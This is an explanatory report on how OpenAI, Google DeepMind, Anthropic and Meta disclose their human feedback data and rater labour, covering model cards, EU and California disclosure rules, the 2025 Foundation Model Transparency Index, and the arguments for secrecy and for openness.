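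The newer OpenAI row combines two documents from September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in a single sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering. OpenAI's summary of the same model's training content, written under EU law, gives more detail. The newer Google DeepMind row covers the cards for Gemini Omni Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, along with Google's summary of Gemini's training data.

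| Documents | Raters | Labels | Instructions | Selection | Pay | Vendor names | User data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4V card, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra card and EU summary, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 1.0 report, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |
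| Google DeepMind: Gemini cards and data summary, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Anthropic: Claude 3 card, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 card, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Meta: Llama 3 report, 2024 | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |

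Meta has only one row. The best evidence on its later models is an outside score, which fell steeply.

None of the labs gives the number of raters or names a vendor. Meta comes closest to reporting how many labels it collected, but it gives hours of transcribed speech rather than a number of comparisons. Meta's report describes the raters' task in some detail but doesn't include the guidelines they followed.

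Three labs disclose a little about whom they chose. OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" on data about office tasks, Google used experts in unnamed fields, and Meta hired professional voice actors. Google's 2023 report includes the living-wage clause and Anthropic's 2026 card includes a general promise of fair pay, but neither gives a rate.

OpenAI's EU summary is the clearest of these documents about user data. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with that model, and "yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Both answers can be true because the public couldn't use GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the conversations would have been with earlier models. OpenAI also ticked text, images, video and audio as the kinds of user data involved, so the training data may include photographs and recordings that people uploaded.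 The summary doesn't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or users' choices between two answers.

### Anthropic's account since Claude 3

Anthropic's most detailed public description of its human feedback is from 2022 and covers only text. As Lambert describes it, a rater held a conversation with the model, chose between two answers on an eight-point scale, and could add notes or rate the whole conversation. The scale had no midpoint, so raters couldn't rate the answers as equal. Anthropic then trained its reward model only on which answer the rater preferred, discarding how strongly they preferred it.

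The 2024 Claude 3 card was broader but vaguer. Some of the training data came from labelling services and paid contractors. Workers on data work platforms chose the outputs they preferred, judged outputs on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The card also stated that Anthropic hadn't trained the models on prompts or outputs from its users.

In addition to human feedback, Anthropic used AI feedback through Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to principles written by people. The model then compares answers using the same principles. Anthropic didn't state in the card how many of the comparisons came from people and how many from a model.

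Anthropic covers the workers in a short section of its 2026 cards called "Crowd workers". The section appears in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview and the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it takes up two sentences in more than 200 pages. Anthropic writes that workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working practices. Its contracts with the platforms include standards for workers' wellbeing, but Anthropic doesn't describe them in the card.

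The same card's training data section lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It doesn't mention contractors or users, but "private datasets" could include data from both, so the omission doesn't mean that Anthropic stopped using it. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, allows training on users' inputs and outputs unless they opt out.

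Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews model cards, found "no meaningful differences" between the new card's training section and earlier ones (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In June, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* had listed the training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

In its notice on model training, Anthropic says that the model writes several responses to a prompt and people judge them on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In another document, Anthropic describes Claude's current constitution as a set of ethical principles that Claude learns to apply through its own reasoning. Human trainers also review Claude's responses during training, according to the same document, "reinforcing better and safer outputs over thousands of iterations".

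That last phrase could mean thousands of rounds in which people read new answers, or thousands of training steps in which a reward model trained on earlier human feedback scores the answers. The second would take far less human work. The September card says that post-training is meant to make Claude's behaviour match the constitution, but doesn't say whether raters use the constitution when they compare answers.

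None of these statements about crowd workers, criteria or principles is specific to images. Claude answers only in text, so people giving feedback on images would be judging written answers. The September card reports results on four multimodal benchmarks but doesn't say whether anyone compared answers about pictures during training. Anthropic's closest disclosure is the Claude 3 card's account of staff testing the model with harmful images.

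A leaked document from the data vendor Surge AI listed sites that workers on a Claude project could or couldn't use, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Surge AI took the document offline. Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list, which Surge AI had reportedly created independently. If so, a lab may not know all the instructions its raters receive, and would have to collect them from its vendors before it could publish them.

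### How disclosure has changed

Google now discloses less about its human feedback than it did in 2023. The Gemini 1.0 report described the order of the training stages, the sources of the prompts, the use of experts and the living-wage clause. It also reported how much RLHF improved answers about images. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image describes the training feedback only as "human and critic feedback".

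Part of this difference comes from the kind of document, since a model card is a short summary with less room for methods than a research report. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image also differs from the models in most of the 2023 report's tests because it is an image generator. A technical report on a recent Gemini model would be a fairer comparison. But someone who reads only the recent cards learns much less about the people involved than a reader in 2023 did.

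OpenAI disclosed less to begin with and has since removed some of that detail. It listed users and human trainers as sources of training data in its account of GPT-5.2 and again in the GPT-Live card in July 2026. The corresponding passage in the GPT-6 Astra card, published that September, mentions neither users nor trainers.

This loss is small because the earlier documents never separated users' contributions from those of paid trainers. OpenAI's EU summary also restored some of the information and added the names of the products from which OpenAI collects user data. The summary and the card are dated only a day apart, so OpenAI was evidently willing to disclose these facts when a form called for them.

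Anthropic's cards still include a passage on crowd workers, and the recent version adds the promise about pay. But Anthropic answered the question of user data directly in its 2024 card and doesn't address it in the September 2026 card. The omission matters more now that Anthropic may train on users' conversations.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 is still the best account any of the four labs has published of how raters compare answers about images. Many later details about Meta's human feedback, such as those about Mercor's Musen project and Sama's workers in Nairobi, came from journalists and workers instead.

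### What the transparency index measures

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such changes across the industry in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each satisfactory disclosure. The four labs' entries were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4, all of which accept images.

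Three of the indicators concern data that people made for training:

- **Sources:** the five largest sources of new human-generated data.
- **Instructions:** what the developer told the people who produced it.
- **Working conditions:** how the workers were paid, where they were and what protections they had.

Two other indicators cover which products supplied user data for training and how the company informed those users. All five belong to a group of 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model. The average company earned 9.2 of the 34 points, and half of the companies earned 6 or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic earned at most 3 each, so each missed at least two of the five indicators on human and user data.

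Relying on a vendor is little excuse for missing a point, because a company can generally earn it by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does, or by making clear that a contract forbids the disclosure. A lab whose vendor sets the pay could therefore score by naming the vendor, but none of the labs names one in the documents in the table.

Across all 100 indicators, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. But Wan and colleagues had also made the test harder. They added 55 new indicators and left only 9 unchanged, so growing secrecy may not fully explain the fall.

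Rankings are more informative, because every company faced the harder test. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. The new questions may have favored some companies, but they are unlikely to explain a reversal this large. Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had published before.

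Human labour was one of the areas in which companies released the most new information in 2024, but some of them only clarified that they used none. Those clarifications are useful, but they don't cover conditions at companies that do hire raters.

OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports for the 2025 edition. Anthropic didn't, so Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help compile one from public documents and gave Anthropic the chance to respond. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, which may have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, so careless scoring is probably a smaller problem than the choice of indicators.

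The index scores each model as a whole, without separate scores for images, audio and text. A company could earn the point for instructions by publishing its rules for rating text, even if it never explained how raters check a caption against a photograph.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's completed form for GPT-6 Astra shows what information the form covers.

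| Section of the form | Where human feedback might appear |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Open collections of comparisons |
| Private datasets from third parties | Comparisons bought ready-made from a vendor |
| Data collected by web crawlers | None |
| User data | Conversations, and possibly ratings |
| Synthetic data | Answers or labels written by models |
| Other sources | Work by staff, contractors and vendors |

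The "other sources" section covers any training data that the earlier sections miss, so the form does include preference labels, but it has no separate field for them. In its two-sentence entry, OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, and gives the work with professionals as an example. This wording could equally describe written answers, rankings or corrections.

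The form has no fields for data workers' number, location, pay or instructions, and OpenAI didn't volunteer any of this. It asks for the size of the training data, but only as one broad range for each kind of content. For images, OpenAI ticked "more than 1 billion", and it could add or remove a million images with human labels without changing that answer.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish documentation on the data they used to train generative AI systems, including its sources, content types and modifications, according to the entry *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does or how well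 it performs.

The California law probably covers preference labels, because a lab that fine-tunes a model on new comparisons may have to publish new documentation, which would make little sense if it could leave out the comparisons. The law probably doesn't cover the workers. A vendor might count as a source of data, but the requirements AGORA lists concern the datasets, not the pay or conditions of the people who made them.

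The law also lets developers decide how much to reveal. It requires "high-level" information without defining the term, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). It has no provisions on trade secrets either, so it's unclear how much a developer may withhold on those grounds. Another law firm, Davis+Gilbert, notes that the law sets no specific penalty for developers who don't comply.

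OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their training data documentation by 1 January, while xAI sued California's attorney general. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as a short summary and says other developers will probably model theirs on these early examples. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general terms and left out details that companies consider competitively sensitive.

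Both sets of rules are better suited to questions about copyright and privacy than about labour. Davis+Gilbert lists copyright infringement and the use of personal information among the concerns behind such laws. An artist can use these documents to learn whether a lab collects pictures from the web, but they contain nothing that would help a rater compare pay across projects.

### The arguments for secrecy and openness

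Competition is the simplest reason for secrecy. Lambert describes a six-week contract with weekly deliveries, worth about $500,000, as a smaller one, and labs may spend millions on data that never improves a finished model. A lab that published its comparisons would give competitors data it had paid for and show them where its models fail.

The strength of this argument depends on the age of the data. Comparisons go out of date as models change, so a lab would lose less by publishing those that are a few years old. The instructions may stay useful for longer because they describe what the lab considers a good answer.

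OpenAI also gave safety as a reason for withholding details in 2023. This is persuasive for red-team data, since a list of successful attacks could help people repeat them on models that still have the same weakness. Rater instructions on harmful content could also help someone write a request that falls just inside the rules. But it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many people compared everyday images, or what they earned.

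Labs also have obligations to other parties. Lambert warns that vendors' standard contracts often prohibit customers from releasing the data they buy. A small research team may have to accept those terms, but a customer that provides a fifth of a vendor's revenue could probably negotiate. Releasing users' photographs and conversations is harder to justify, because people who agreed to training didn't necessarily agree to publication.

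Lambert points out that labs use a limited number of choices between two texts to represent a broad and varied set of human preferences. Most of the people making those choices are paid professionals, and their workplace may affect what they choose. Tight time limits, for example, can make them miss faults. One argument for openness is that researchers can't study such effects in a finished model unless they know who rated the data and under what conditions.

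Secrecy also affects who can use human feedback. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that many new teams avoid it by using AI feedback or existing reward models. They then inherit those models' mistakes. Wan and colleagues count competition among the reasons for transparency, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's argument. Secrecy protects the lead of a company that already has good data, because openness would help others catch up.

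Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of such data he knows of are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. A company can let anyone download a model without revealing how human feedback shaped it, as Meta does with Llama.

Zhang and colleagues published both the human rankings and the methods behind MM-RLHF, but they applied the data to models that others had already trained, some of which had already been through post-training. MM-RLHF therefore isn't a clear exception to Lambert's observation. Lambert is writing mainly about language models, but his observation still holds for a model whose developer has opened all of its human preference data, and MM-RLHF shows that the obstacle isn't technical.

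IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the transparency index and satisfied six indicators that no other company did, which suggests that a company can disclose much more and stay in business. Its model, Granite 3.3, handles only text, and IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may insist on documentation before they buy. OpenAI and Anthropic compete more directly to build the best model, so they may have more to lose from publishing their methods.

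That difference is a better reason to withhold prompts and instructions than to withhold basic facts about the workforce. A lab could publish the number of raters, their countries, their pay range and how often they agreed without revealing any comparisons. Pay ranges might help a competitor recruit specialists, but vendors already advertise their rates. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported both the size of its workforce and the agreement rate.
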